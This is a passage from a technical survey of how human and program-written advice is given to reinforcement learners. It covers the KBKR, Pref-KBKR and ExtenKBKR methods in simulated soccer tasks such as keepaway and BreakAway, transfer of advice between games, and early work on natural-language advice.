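Extra information alone doesn't explain the four results. Hold advice clearly helped, although the learner already had the relevant distance. Edge advice supplied new information but brought no consistent benefit. Extra information may still have contributed to the gain from quadrant advice. A better test would have given the unadvised learner the same information as additional features, or restricted the advice to the 13 features the learner already had.

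Giving the advice unit more information also weakens the learner's ability to correct it. Suppose passing is worth 11 in a group of situations that look identical to the learner, and quadrant advice adds a bonus of 2 in half of them. F would need to be 9 where the advice applies and 11 where it doesn't, but it can't distinguish the two halves, so it settles at about 10. The keeper then values the pass at about 12 when the rule applies and 10 when it doesn't, and further practice won't remove either error. Misleading quadrant advice could therefore affect the keeper's choices indefinitely. The learner could cancel bad hold advice almost completely, however, because its overlapping intervals can represent a change at 8 metres quite precisely.

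Kuhlmann and colleagues also let the players see in all directions, so the advice unit could always evaluate its conditions accurately. Players in the simulator normally see only a 90-degree cone. With that view, a keeper might hold the ball because it can't see the taker running up behind it.

Stone and colleagues had already trained keepers with the narrow view, though without advice. Each keeper remembered where it had last seen the other players, and lowered its confidence in each position by 1% per step. Confidence falls below one half after 69 steps, or almost seven seconds, and a taker can cross much of the field in that time. After training, these keepers held the ball for 9.6 to 11.1 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds in earlier experiments with full, noise-free vision. Nobody tested the advice unit under the harder conditions.

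### When pieces of advice conflict

An adviser would normally want to give more than one rule. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that when two or more rules were active at once, the keepers usually still did better than without advice, but worse than with each rule on its own. They suggest that rules favouring different actions cancelled each other out.

The advice rules could often conflict. Suppose no taker is within 8 metres of the ball and one teammate is alone in another quarter of the field. Hold advice adds 2 to the value of holding, and quadrant advice adds 2 to the value of passing to that teammate, so the difference between the two values is the same as without advice. The advice still has some effect, because both actions gain 2 over a pass to the other teammate. Hold and lane advice are also likely to conflict, because at least one passing lane is probably open when the takers are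 far from the ball.

Every rule has the same strength, so the advice unit cannot give more weight to the more reliable ones. If bonuses for the same action add up, two poor rules for passing will outweigh one good rule for holding. RATLE was more flexible because each rule had its own weights, so training could weaken one rule while leaving another strong. Maclin reported in his 1995 thesis that the benefits of several pieces of advice added up, and Kuhlmann and colleagues hoped for the same result.

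Combining advice had already caused trouble for the coach that won the 2003 competition. In tests that Kuhlmann and Stone describe, a team given advice about its formation outscored one opponent by an average of 2.6 goals. With hand-written rules about general strategy added, the team trailed that opponent by an average of 1.6 goals. Against another opponent, adding the rules reduced the average deficit from 3.3 goals to 0.5.

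An adviser could prevent some conflicts by writing more careful conditions, such as applying quadrant advice only when a taker is within 8 metres, so that it never competes with hold advice. CLang allows this, but the adviser would have to compare each new rule with all the earlier ones and decide which takes priority. The 2004 experiments did not include this fix, and Kuhlmann and colleagues left the problem of making combined advice add up for future work.

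## Advice as constraints on the value function

An adviser can state a condition that the Q-values should meet, for instance that shooting from a certain area is worth at least 1. The learner then looks for Q-values that fit its experience and also meet the condition, or miss it by as little as possible. If experience alone puts the value at 1.4, the condition is already met and the advice has no effect, whereas a fixed bonus would still raise the value.

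*Knowledge-Based Kernel Approximation* (Mangasarian, Shavlik and Wild, 2004) introduced a way to impose such conditions on whole regions of situations. The method, which later papers call knowledge-based kernel regression (KBKR), can fit any numerical function, and its first tests did not involve reinforcement learning.

### Fitting Q-values with a linear program

The Wisconsin group's soccer learners stored their games and fitted a separate formula for each action at regular intervals. The formula for shooting is

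Q(shoot) = w·x + b

where x holds the features of the situation, w holds one weight per feature, and b is an offset. For every stored step at which an attacker shot, the system computes a target with the Sarsa rule and the latest model. It then looks for the weights that come closest to the targets.

Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, summarise what this procedure, support-vector regression, minimises:

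ModelSize + C × DataMisfit

ModelSize is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. DataMisfit is the sum of the absolute differences between the formula's outputs and the targets. The penalty on size drives most weights to zero, which keeps the formula simple and makes it less likely to fit noise. A larger C favours accuracy over simplicity.

This is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve such problems exactly. Absolute differences are not linear, so the method gives each example a slack variable s and requires that

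−s ≤ prediction − target ≤ s

If the prediction is 0.7 and the target is 1.0, s has to be at least 0.3. The objective penalizes s, so its optimal value is exactly 0.3.

The "kernel" in KBKR measures how similar two situations are. The general version computes values from similarities to stored examples, so the value function can be curved. The soccer learners used tile coding instead. When the Wisconsin group tried kernels on keepaway's 13 raw features, the keepers held the ball for about five seconds, barely longer than keepers that acted at random.

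### One inequality for a whole region

KBKR accepts advice in the form

Bx ≤ d implies f(x) ≥ h·x + β

The left side describes where the advice applies, with one row of the matrix B and one entry of d for each condition. The right side gives a lower bound on the function, and this bound may depend on the features through h.

Take the rule that shooting is worth at least 1 when the attacker is within 15 metres of the goal and has an angle of at least 25 degrees past the goalkeeper. The second condition is a "greater than" condition, so both sides change sign:

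| Condition | Distance | Angle | Other 11 features | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance ≤ 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| −angle ≤ −25 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −25 |

The limit doesn't depend on any feature, so h is 0 and β is 1.

The region contains infinitely many positions, but a linear program can only handle a finite list of inequalities. Mangasarian and colleagues proved that, for a linear formula, the rule holds throughout the region exactly when there are numbers u ≥ 0, one for each condition, such that

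w + Bᵀu = h and b − d·u ≥ β

For the shooting rule, the equation on the left makes the weight on distance −u₁, the weight on angle u₂ and every other weight 0. The inequality on the right becomes

b − 15u₁ + 25u₂ ≥ 1

The value of shooting therefore cannot rise with distance or fall as the angle widens. Its lowest value in the region is at the corner, 15 metres out with an angle of 25 degrees, and the inequality checks that corner. For example, the formula

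Q(shoot) = 1.1 − 0.04 × distance + 0.02 × angle

gives exactly 1.0 at the corner and 1.5 at 10 metres and 40 degrees.

The zero weights on the other features caused trouble when the Wisconsin group applied the method to soccer. Mathematically, a feature that the rule doesn't mention could have any value from minus infinity to infinity, so any nonzero weight on it would break the rule somewhere. The group solved this by adding the legal range of every feature to the rule's conditions. Suppose the time left runs from 0 to 10 seconds, and the value of shooting falls by 0.03 for each second left. The value is then lowest with 10 seconds left, so the learner can keep this weight if it raises b by 0.3.

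Mangasarian and colleagues tested KBKR on a wave-shaped function with a peak of 1 at zero. They supplied 52 noisy values away from the peak and three values at the peak, two of which were badly wrong. Without advice, the fitted curve had an average error of 0.311. Adding a rule that the function is at least 0.90 within 0.25 of zero reduced the error to 0.090. This was an ideal case for advice, because the rule was true and covered the place where the data were misleading.

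### When experience contradicts the advice

KBKR lets the learner break the rule at a price. It adds slack variables to both of the conditions on u, just as it does for the training examples. The learner then minimises

ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + µ × AdviceMisfit

A simplified example with a single penalty of µ = 10 shows how the learner weighs errors on the data against departures from the advice. Suppose that shots from the advised region are really worth 0.6 and make up 5% of the examples. Maclin and colleagues set C to 100 divided by the number of examples, so the data term is 100 times the average error. If the learner follows the advice and values these shots at 1, it makes an error of 0.4 on 5% of the examples, which adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 to the objective. If it values them at 0.6, it misses the advised value by 0.4, which adds 10 × 0.4 = 4. A value of 0.8 would add 3, so the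 learner minimizes the objective by following the advice fully.

More shots of the same kind would not change this result. C shrinks as the number of examples grows, so only the share of contradictory examples matters. The balance shifts mainly because the designers made the penalty fade according to the formula exp(−games/2500):

| Games played | Share of the penalty left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
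| 1,000 | 67% |
| 2,500 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 25,000 | 0.005% |

In the example, ignoring the advice incurs a smaller total penalty than following it after about 1,730 games, when the advice penalty has halved. If the contradictory shots made up only 1% of the examples, this would take about 5,760 games. The penalty for ignoring good advice shrinks on the same schedule, but by then the learner should have enough experience to support that advice. The fading weight in PIES works similarly.

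### First results in keepaway

The Wisconsin group first used KBKR in a reinforcement learner in 2005, on keepaway. They wrote two rules, based on the advice that Kuhlmann and colleagues had given their keepers. The rule about holding the ball was:

IF distance_to_nearest_taker ≥ 8
THEN Q(hold) ≥ averageQ + distance_to_nearest_taker − 8

Q-values are measured in seconds of possession. The system computes averageQ from the training examples, so the adviser doesn't have to know a typical value. If the nearest taker is 11 metres away, holding the ball should be worth at least 3 seconds more than average. The passing rule applies when a taker is closing in, a teammate is farther away than the takers, and the passing lane is at least 45 degrees wide. It values the pass at 0.1 seconds above average per degree of lane width, up to 6 seconds.

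The group ran each learner ten times. After 2,500 games, the advised keepers held the ball significantly longer than the unadvised ones (p < 0.01). The group also added Kuhlmann and colleagues' fixed bonus to its own unadvised learner and found no improvement. It gave no details of that test, and a bonus of a different size might have worked better.

### Why people struggle to name a Q-value

In BreakAway, the rule "Q(shoot) ≥ 1" means that a shot has at least a 50% chance of going in, because a goal earns 2, a missed shot earns 0, and there is no discounting. An adviser who knew the reward scheme could work this out.

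A pass is much harder to value because its worth depends on what the attackers do afterwards. They rarely score at the start of training, so even a good pass will probably end in a reward of −1. The same pass may be worth more than 1 once they have learned to score. No single value is right throughout training, even though passing may always have been the best choice.

The numbers also depend on the reward scheme. In 2006 the same group changed the rewards to 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else, so "Q(shoot) ≥ 1" would require every shot to go in. The example rule in their paper that year used 0.9, which would still require nine goals in ten shots.

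A learner may satisfy a constraint on the advised action's value and still choose a different action. If it assigns a value of 1.1 to shooting and 1.2 to passing, it satisfies the rule about shooting but passes because passing has the higher value.

Maclin and colleagues removed the number by letting the adviser compare two actions. In their extension, Pref-KBKR, the advice "prefer shooting to passing" becomes

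Bx ≤ d implies Q(shoot) − Q(pass) ≥ β

B and d are the same as before, but β is now only the margin by which shooting should have the higher value. It can be very small because the learner takes the action with the highest value. The group used a margin of 0.01 in its 2006 experiments.

Pref-KBKR converts the advice into linear conditions as before, using the difference between the two actions' weights in place of w. Because a preference connects two actions' formulas, Pref-KBKR has to solve for all the actions at once, whereas KBKR could fit each action's formula separately.

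Suppose the advice is to prefer shooting to passing in a region where experience gives shooting a value of 0.4 and passing 0.5. With a margin of 0.01, the learner has to close a gap of 0.11. It can raise the value of shooting, lower the value of passing, or do both, and it picks the change with the smallest total penalty. If it has seen many passes from there but hardly any shots, it will mostly raise the value of shooting, because few examples contradict that change. Experience therefore still determines most of the values, even though the adviser decides which action should have the higher one.

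Stating values directly makes more sense when an expert can measure what the function describes. Lauer and Bloch (2008), in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Regression*, also turned prior knowledge into linear programs and used them to estimate how much burnt gas remains in the cylinder of a petrol engine. An engineer may well know the plausible range of that quantity, but nobody has a similar sense of the Q-value of a pass.

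In the system described in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), advisers rate situations. For example, an adviser can state that a square with a hole in it is "likely not beneficial", and the system then changes the probability of the actions that lead there from neighbouring squares. Advisers can express uncertainty and don't need to estimate future reward, but they still have to write in a specialised language.

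### Preferences in BreakAway

Maclin and colleagues tested Pref-KBKR in BreakAway. The attackers pooled their experience to train one model, which only the player with the ball used. The other attacker ran to the ball if it could get there first, and otherwise moved to a good shooting position and waited for a pass. The goalkeeper followed a fixed strategy of blocking the path from the ball to the centre of the goal. A shot automatically went to the left, centre or right of the goal, whichever the goalkeeper was blocking least.

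In a comparison with ten runs of 25,000 games each, Pref-KBKR was earning significantly more reward per game by the end than either KBKR or a learner without advice (p < 0.001 in both cases).

This result doesn't prove that preferences are a better form of advice than values, because the two advised learners received different advice:

| Situation | Advice to KBKR | Advice to Pref-KBKR |
|---|---|---|
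| Within 15 m of the goal, angle past the goalkeeper at least 25° | Shooting is worth at least 1 | Prefer shooting to all five other actions |
| More than 15 m out, teammate closer to the goal and at least 3 m from the goalkeeper | Pass | Prefer passing to all five other actions |
| More than 15 m out and closer than the teammate | Move ahead | None |
| More than 15 m out | Don't move away from the goal | None |
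| Angle with the top-left corner of the field below 20° | Don't move left | None |
| Angle with the top-left corner of the field above 160° | Don't move right | None |

KBKR received advice about more situations, and some of the extra advice may have done harm. Its rules against an action required that action's Q-value to be below the training-set average, which is a crude limit. Pref-KBKR received advice about only two situations, but that advice specified which action to prefer over all the others. A fairer test would have given both learners rules about the same two situations. Maclin and colleagues also used the same penalties for both methods without trying other settings, and those penalties may have suited one form of advice better.

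The comparison with the unadvised learner is more convincing. Maclin and colleagues tried several values of C for that learner and used the best one for all three learners, so they didn't tune C to favor the advised ones.

The advised attackers also still did better after 25,000 games, when the penalty for ignoring a preference had fallen to almost nothing. This is probably because advice changes which experience the learner collects. Attackers who shoot from good positions early see more goals and can learn more about how to score, and they keep some of those early games as training examples. Kuhlmann and colleagues had also found a lasting improvement in keepaway, but they never withdrew their bonus.

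The improvement did not always last. Torrey, Walker and colleagues tested a single piece of advice in a harder version of BreakAway, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. The advice was to shoot at a part of the goal if it was less than 10 metres away and the angle past the goalkeeper was more than 40 degrees. Over 25 runs, advised attackers scored significantly more often than unadvised ones for about the first 1,750 games. After that, both groups scored in about half their games, compared with about 1% for attackers who acted at random.

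### Checking the advice at sample points

KBKR doesn't always break a rule in the way an adviser would want. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues point out in their 2006 paper, *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods*, that KBKR's slack variables effectively rotate or shift the boundaries of the region where the rule applies. Suppose the shooting rule is right except when a teammate stands in front of an open goal. Moving the boundary from 15 to 12 metres would not express this exception.

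Their simpler method, ExtenKBKR, drops the variables u and applies the rule only at individual positions. It searches the stored examples for positions that meet the rule's conditions, and adds one inequality for each:

Q(shoot) at this position + m ≥ β

Each position has its own slack m, so if shooting is a poor choice in a few positions, the learner incurs a penalty for those exceptions and follows the rule in the others. Preferences work the same way, with a difference between two Q-values on the left side of the constraint.

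ExtenKBKR also produces a smaller linear program than KBKR does. With kernels and 800 training examples, one rule about a single value adds roughly 800 × 800 = 640,000 non-zero numbers to KBKR's program. If 100 of the examples match the rule, ExtenKBKR adds about 80,000. In BreakAway, ExtenKBKR took about half the computing time of KBKR.

In ExtenKBKR, a rule has no effect where there are no sample points. KBKR can impose a rule even on a region the learner has never visited, which is where advice should be most useful. ExtenKBKR compensates by inventing positions that match the rule. It doesn't need to know what would happen there, because the rule supplies the limit on the value. In the BreakAway experiment, the system ensured that each rule had between 10 and 100 matching positions. When it first trained, it added 19 invented positions to about 300 real examples.

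Maclin and colleagues first compared the methods on two artificial functions with slightly inaccurate advice. One rule set a lower limit of 4 on a function wherever four inputs were all at least 0.7, although the function's true value at the corner of that region is about 3.55. With few training examples, KBKR did poorly because the inaccurate rules had too much influence. ExtenKBKR did better, especially when it could generate up to five positions per rule.

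The preference advice for BreakAway consisted of three rules. The first told attackers to move ahead when they were at least 15 metres from the goal, and the second told them to shoot at the left side when they were close and had a wide angle. The third rule, which had six conditions, told an attacker in the lower-right corner to draw the goalkeeper to that side and then pass to its teammate, who would have an open shot. The attackers played 100 random games before they received this advice.

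Over ten runs, ExtenKBKR scored significantly more often than the unadvised learner at all five checkpoints between 1,000 and 5,000 games, and KBKR did so at the first three. The advice penalty decayed much faster than in the 2005 experiment. For ExtenKBKR, it started at 100,000 but had fallen below 0.001 by 2,000 games, so it could not have directly caused the later advantage.

Some of the advantage may have come from tuning. Maclin and colleagues chose each method's settings in short practice runs of 1,000 games, repeated five times. They considered four values of C for every method, and five penalty strengths for each advised method. If they tried every combination, they tested 20 settings for each advised method and four for the unadvised learner. The practice runs would have taken 220,000 games, more than the 150,000 in the experiment. Tuning on this scale is a large example of the "hidden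 tuning problem" that Brys and Taylor described for reward shaping.

### The costs of solving everything again

RATLE and the advice unit's learner both correct their estimates after every action. Researchers had no comparable way to update a support-vector learner, so Maclin and colleagues discarded the old weights every 100 games and solved the whole linear program again. A run of 25,000 games required 250 solutions. The learner could not correct mistakes between retrainings, so if a new rule made an attacker shoot from hopeless positions, the attacker would keep doing so until the next one.

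The linear program grows with the number of examples, so they also had to limit the learner to at most 2,000 examples per action. They drew half of these evenly from all the earlier games and half mainly from recent ones, which show the current style of play.

Choosing examples badly could teach the learner that an action is always good. As training progresses, keepers mostly hold the ball when holding is sensible, so nearly all the examples of holding have high values. Suppose 1,000 of these examples have a value of 100 and 10 have a value of 0. A formula that ignores the situation and always gives 100 fits almost perfectly, but it will also give holding a high value when a taker is about to steal the ball. The Wisconsin group reduced this problem in keepaway by heavily penalising the offset b, which forced the formula to use the features. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer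 Learning via Advice Taking*, later reserved a quarter of the examples for exploratory actions so that the learner wouldn't forget bad moves. When there weren't enough real examples, the system created more by using its current model to estimate the values of actions that weren't taken.

Long lists of advice made the problem even larger. Torrey and colleagues switched to ExtenKBKR when they had more advice than Pref-KBKR could handle efficiently.

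With Pref-KBKR, an adviser no longer had to name a Q-value, but the designer still had to choose several numbers, including how heavily to penalize a broken preference and how quickly to reduce that penalty. These choices determine how long bad advice can affect the learner, as the example with the 5% of shots showed. They are also harder to explain in soccer terms than a distance or an angle.

### Preferences when the reward is unknown

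In 2013 two groups applied similar constraints to learning from demonstrations. *Learning from Limited Demonstrations* (Kim, Farahmand and colleagues, 2013) turned an expert's recorded actions into linear constraints on a reinforcement learner, which could cope with few or inaccurate examples. The expert needed no advice language but could not state a general rule.

*Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) used general advice in inverse reinforcement learning. In this setting, the program watches someone perform a task and infers which rewards would make that behaviour sensible, instead of being given a reward. It then works out how to act to collect those rewards.

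This method is also a linear program, but its unknowns are the rewards of the states. It chooses rewards that make the demonstrator's action in each state worth more than the alternatives, by as wide a margin as possible. Unlike the soccer learners, it needs a model of how actions change the state.

An adviser can add three kinds of preference. The first compares actions, for example that a driver at a red light in the United States may turn right but not left. An adviser can also prefer some states to others according to their long-term value, or compare their immediate rewards directly. Each preference becomes an inequality, such as

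Q(turn right) − Q(turn left) ≥ ζ + δ

The adviser sets δ, the minimum margin, and the program tries to make the additional gap ζ as large as it can.

Kunapuli and colleagues illustrated the method with a demonstrator who moved at random on a 10-by-10 grid. The random moves didn't indicate a goal, so without advice the program inferred a reward of 0 everywhere. When they advised it to move diagonally in nine squares between the start and the goal, it inferred rewards that led along the diagonal, with all the useful information coming from the advice.

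The method was also tested on four simulated tasks: crossing a grid with pits, sailing across a lake, controlling traffic lights and driving on a motorway. Advice improved performance in all four. In the grid task, learners that had only demonstrations reached the goal at most half the time, while advised learners came close to the best possible behaviour.

Preferences between states worked better than preferences between actions in three of the tasks, with driving as the exception. They also seemed to require far fewer pieces of advice. For the traffic lights, the researchers gave 2 pieces about states and 45 about actions. But one piece of advice about states can compare two large groups of states, which produces an inequality for every pair drawn from the two groups. In the traffic task, this produced so many inequalities that the researchers had to use a random sample of the less desirable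 states.

Advice helped most in states that the demonstrations didn't cover. A careful driver never leaves the road, so a learner that copies this driver has no information about how to get back onto it. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave advice for states that the demonstrator had never visited, behaviour improved significantly. They also deliberately damaged the advice by removing or altering 10% of the states it mentioned. Missing advice did little harm, because the program could recover some of it from good demonstrations, but incorrect advice did more harm.

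Incorrect advice is also harder to detect in inverse reinforcement learning than in BreakAway, where a bad rule lowers the attackers' reward. Here the advice helps determine the reward, so only the demonstrations can contradict it. The designer sets the relative weights of the advice and the demonstrations by hand. Kunapuli and colleagues gave advice about states in the traffic task 100 times the weight of the demonstrations, and gave advice in the driving task a tenth of the demonstrations' weight.

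## Advice written by a program instead of a person

A preference in Pref-KBKR consists of limits on some features and a choice between two actions, so a program can write one as well as a person can. From 2005, the Wisconsin group and Richard Maclin of the University of Minnesota used such programs for transfer learning, which reuses what was learned in one task to speed up learning in another. For example, after a team had mastered keepaway, a program examined what the team had learned and wrote advice for BreakAway. The BreakAway learner could refine or discard this advice like any other.

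Copying the old Q-values would have been simpler, but the two games have different rewards. A keeper receives a reward of 1 for every time step, so its Q-values can be as large as the number of steps in a game, while no position in BreakAway has a value above 2. Preferences avoid this problem because they only compare actions.

### Comparing Q-values from the old game

In 2005 Torrey, Walker and colleagues, in *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task*, trained three keepers against two takers. They used the keepers' Q-value formulas to advise two BreakAway attackers who faced only a goalkeeper. A person had to supply a mapping, which is a table that matches the actions and features of the two games:

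| Keepaway | BreakAway |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball | Move ahead |
| Pass to the nearer teammate | Pass to the teammate |
| Distance to the nearer teammate | Distance to the teammate |
| Other distances between players | Largest possible value |
| Passing angles and distances to the centre of the field | Middle of the range |

The goalkeeper doesn't chase the ball as takers do, so the researchers didn't match it with a taker. They used the maximum value for each distance to a taker, as if the takers were too far away to matter. Only one of keepaway's 13 features had a real counterpart in this table.

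The table also had no counterpart for shooting, so the researchers had the attacker pretend that a teammate was standing in the goal. Passing to this imaginary teammate meant shooting, and the passing angle became the angle between the teammate's part of the goal and the goalkeeper. One extra table placed the teammate in the left side of the goal, and another placed it in the right side. *Knowledge Transfer Via Advice Taking* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2005) lists this trick among the parallels that a human adviser could point out.

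The program then puts BreakAway's features into the keepaway formulas. Suppose the keepers had learned these simplified formulas:

Q(pass) = 3 + 0.1 × passing angle

Q(hold) = 2 + 0.2 × distance to the nearest taker

If the largest possible distance is 20 metres, holding is always worth 2 + 4 = 6. The program recommends an action only if its value is at least 1 higher than the alternatives, so shooting must be worth at least 7. This requires an angle of at least 40 degrees between the left side of the goal and the goalkeeper. The resulting advice is to prefer shooting left to moving ahead whenever the angle is at least that large. This condition is a linear inequality, the form that Pref-KBKR accepts.

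In the experiment, the program wrote five rules, one for each of keepaway's three actions and one for each imaginary pass. Over ten runs of 10,000 games, the advised attackers did slightly worse than unadvised ones at first, but they moved ahead after about 2,500 games and kept a modest lead until the end. The gain may have been small because the mapping replaced so many features with constants.

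The real rules were also too complicated for a person to check. The system divided each feature into 64 overlapping intervals, so a keepaway formula could have more than 800 weights.

### Learning a rule about passing

In 2006, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues instead extracted short rules from records of the old games (*Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*). They used inductive logic programming, the method CHILL used to learn a parser, and gave it positive and negative examples of each action. The rules are in first-order logic, so they can contain variables. A rule about passing to the variable "Teammate" covers every teammate, whereas the 2005 method needed a separate formula for each pass.

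The system first selects examples, and *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2006) sets strict criteria to exclude unclear cases. In a positive example of passing, the pass reached the teammate, and its Q-value was above the lowest tenth of the training values and at least 1.05 times that of any other action. A negative example is either a pass that failed or a situation where the keeper took another action and passing had a clearly lower value. If passing was worth 8.0 and holding 7.8, the system discards the example because the ratio is only 1.03.

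A program called Aleph then searches for the rule. It picks a positive example and lists the conditions that hold in it. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that most improves the rule's score, up to seven conditions. To keep the search manageable, it considers only the 25 most informative thresholds for each distance or angle.

The 2006 system's score combined precision and recall, as in the parser tests, but gave more weight to precision. A rule with 90% precision and 40% recall scores 0.81, while a rule with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 0.62. The system therefore favored rules that applied less often but were right more often.

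One rule came from a version of keepaway with four keepers and three takers, in which the keeper could also move with the ball. In plain notation, it runs:

PASS to Teammate IF
Teammate is more than 14 metres away
AND the angle between Teammate and the closest taker is 30 to 150 degrees
AND a taker is less than 7 metres away
AND a player is less than 11 metres away

The keeper should pass when an opponent is close, a teammate is fairly far away and nobody is blocking the pass. The last condition looks redundant, because a taker within 7 metres is also a player within 11 metres.

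### From a rule to advice

A person still had to supply a mapping, but only between objects. For transfer from keepaway to BreakAway with three attackers, the keepers became attackers and both takers became the single defender. Most features needed no matching, because both games used the same terms for distances and angles. Aleph ignored features that BreakAway lacked, such as the distance to the centre of the field. The mapping from BreakAway with two attackers to BreakAway with three shrank from 33 lines to six.

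Pref-KBKR doesn't accept variables, so the system had to remove them. It turned the passing rule into two rules, one for each teammate. A condition such as "some attacker is 10 to 20 metres away" was harder to translate because it is true if either attacker is in that range, and the advice language had no "or". The system used a feature for each attacker that equals 1 if the attacker is in that range and 0 otherwise, and required the two features to add up to at least 1. If two conditions had to hold for the same player, the system created a new feature that combined them.

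The BreakAway learner could also use these new features to calculate its Q-values, so some of the benefit may have come from better features rather than the advice. Torrey and colleagues don't report testing an unadvised learner with the same features.

### What keepaway could not teach

Keepaway has no goal, so its passing rule treats a backward pass like a forward one. The researchers let a person add advice about such differences. For BreakAway they wrote the shooting advice that they later also tested by itself, with its limits of 10 metres and 40 degrees, and two other pieces:

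- Pass only to a teammate who is at least 1 metre closer to the goal.
- If the goal is more than 10 metres away, prefer moving ahead to moving away or shooting.

Torrey and colleagues tested this advice with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, in ten runs of 5,000 games. Attackers with only the transferred passing rule scored more often than unadvised ones for about the first 2,500 games, but the difference was significant only at the 90% confidence level. Attackers who also had the human advice outscored the unadvised ones almost throughout, at the 95% level. They also did significantly better than attackers with only the human advice, and their gain was larger than the sum of the gains from each kind of advice alone. This larger gain is plausible because the human condition about forward passes corrects a specific fault in the transferred rule.

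### Transfer between three games

The group also designed a third game, MoveDownfield, in which attackers try to carry or pass the ball across a line on the opponents' side within 25 seconds. They earn reward for moving forward and lose it for moving back.

Torrey and colleagues compared three ways of transferring knowledge to BreakAway with three attackers. One learner played its first 250 games with the old Q-value formulas and then learned normally. Another received preferences derived by comparing Q-values, and a third received rules learned through inductive logic programming. Each condition had 25 runs of 3,000 games, using five different training runs of the old game.

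They measured the area under each learning curve, which in BreakAway roughly equals the number of goals scored during training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the difference from a learner without transfer:

| Old game | Copied formulas | Preferences from Q-values | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakAway, two attackers | −12 to 101 | 39 to 161 | 64 to 203 |
| MoveDownfield | −170 to −50 | −54 to 71 | 154 to 278 |
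| Keepaway | −161 to −40 | 0 to 121 | 176 to 300 |

Copying the formulas from a different game harmed the attackers, who needed about half the training period to recover. Preferences derived from Q-values were safer but helped little. Torrey (2009), in *Relational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, judged their benefit too small to matter in practice, even where it was statistically significant.

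The table overstates the advantage of learned rules, because the learners that used rules from MoveDownfield and keepaway also received human advice. The learners that used rules from two-attacker BreakAway received no human advice, and in that case the intervals for rules and preferences overlap heavily.

Transfer to larger versions of the other two games also used no human advice. In MoveDownfield, rules from the three-attacker game raised the average reward in the four-attacker game by 1.2 to 2.1 points per game, while preferences raised it by 0.04 to 0.84. In keepaway, only preferences produced a significant gain, and it was small.

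The gains in BreakAway were temporary. Torrey and colleagues found that learners with transferred rules scored significantly more often for about 1,500 games when the rules came from two-attacker BreakAway, 1,750 when they came from MoveDownfield and 2,750 when they came from keepaway. The shooting advice alone also helped for about 1,750 games, so adding rules from MoveDownfield didn't make the advantage last longer, although it may have made it larger.

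### Leaving out or reversing the human advice

Without the shooting advice, rules from MoveDownfield still improved learning in BreakAway significantly, but by less. Including the advice mattered more than its exact wording. Attackers still did well when the researchers changed the shooting conditions from 10 metres and 40 degrees to either 15 metres and 35 degrees or 5 metres and 45 degrees.

The researchers also reversed the inequalities in the human advice, so that it told attackers to pass backwards, shoot from far away at narrow angles and keep moving when close to the goal. Torrey and colleagues report that rules from keepaway no longer brought a significant gain when combined with this bad advice, but the attackers did no worse than those without advice. In the 2006 experiment, the bad advice by itself hurt the attackers at first, but they recovered completely, partly through experience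 and partly because the penalty for ignoring advice faded over time.

Nobody tested a bad mapping in the same way. In 2005 the group had planned to measure the effect of mapping errors, but the later experiments with learned rules varied only the human advice. A mapping error could spoil every rule that mentions the wrongly matched object.

### What remained for the person to do

Advice written by a program could be very long. Comparing Q-values for BreakAway's nine actions can produce 72 rules, one for each ordered pair, so the researchers needed ExtenKBKR.

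The learned rules were short enough for a person to read, and some contained conditions a person might not have thought of. One rule from two-attacker BreakAway recommended shooting only from at least 6 metres, whereas the human advice set a maximum distance. Torrey and colleagues suggest that the rule didn't need a maximum because it also required an angle of at least 52 degrees, which is available only at reasonable distances. They see this as an advantage of learned advice.

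The person now only had to supply a short table of correspondences for closely related games, but still had to explain what was new in more distant ones, which was part of the adviser's old job. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Relational Skill Transfer via Advice Taking* that they would prefer to minimise this role. Other researchers were already trying to automate the table. Torrey describes a method by Taylor and Stone in which the program plays a few games of the new task, learns to predict each action's effects, and matches actions with similar effects.

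The group later tried demonstration instead of advice. The new learner follows a strategy from the old game for its first 100 games and then learns normally. With two-attacker BreakAway as the old game, demonstration gave a better start than advice, but its benefit lasted about 1,000 games, compared with 1,500 for advice. Demonstration is also riskier, because the learner has to follow the old strategy even if it doesn't suit the new game. Torrey recommended demonstration for closely related tasks and advice for more distant ones.

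## What ordinary people could say to these learners

The researchers who built these learners also wrote nearly all the human advice for them. No published experiment appears to have tested RATLE, the CLang advice unit or the Wisconsin group's soccer preferences with advisers from outside the research teams. Maclin and Shavlik described their learner as accepting advice "in a natural manner", but the adviser had to write it in "a simple imperative programming language". It is therefore unknown whether a soccer coach or a keen gamer could have written useful rules. Later studies with other kinds of learners give some idea of what people say when they aren't given a special language to use.

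### One remark about Mario

Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, discuss the remark "Mario should jump on enemies". Anyone who has watched the video game for a minute understands it. A rule in the style of Pref-KBKR would have to look something like this:

IF enemy_distance_right ≥ 1 AND enemy_distance_right ≤ 2.5 AND enemy_height = 0 AND mario_speed ≤ 3 AND can_jump = 1
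THEN PREFER jump_right TO walk_right

Most of this is missing from the remark:

| Part of the rule | What the speaker left open |
|---|---|
| The object | Which things count as enemies, for instance whether a moving shell does |
| Its position | Whether the enemy is to the left, to the right or overhead |
| The thresholds | How close it should be when Mario jumps |
| Mario's own state | How fast he should be moving |
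| The action | Which keys to press, since the game has keys for left, right, jump and speed but none for "jump on" |

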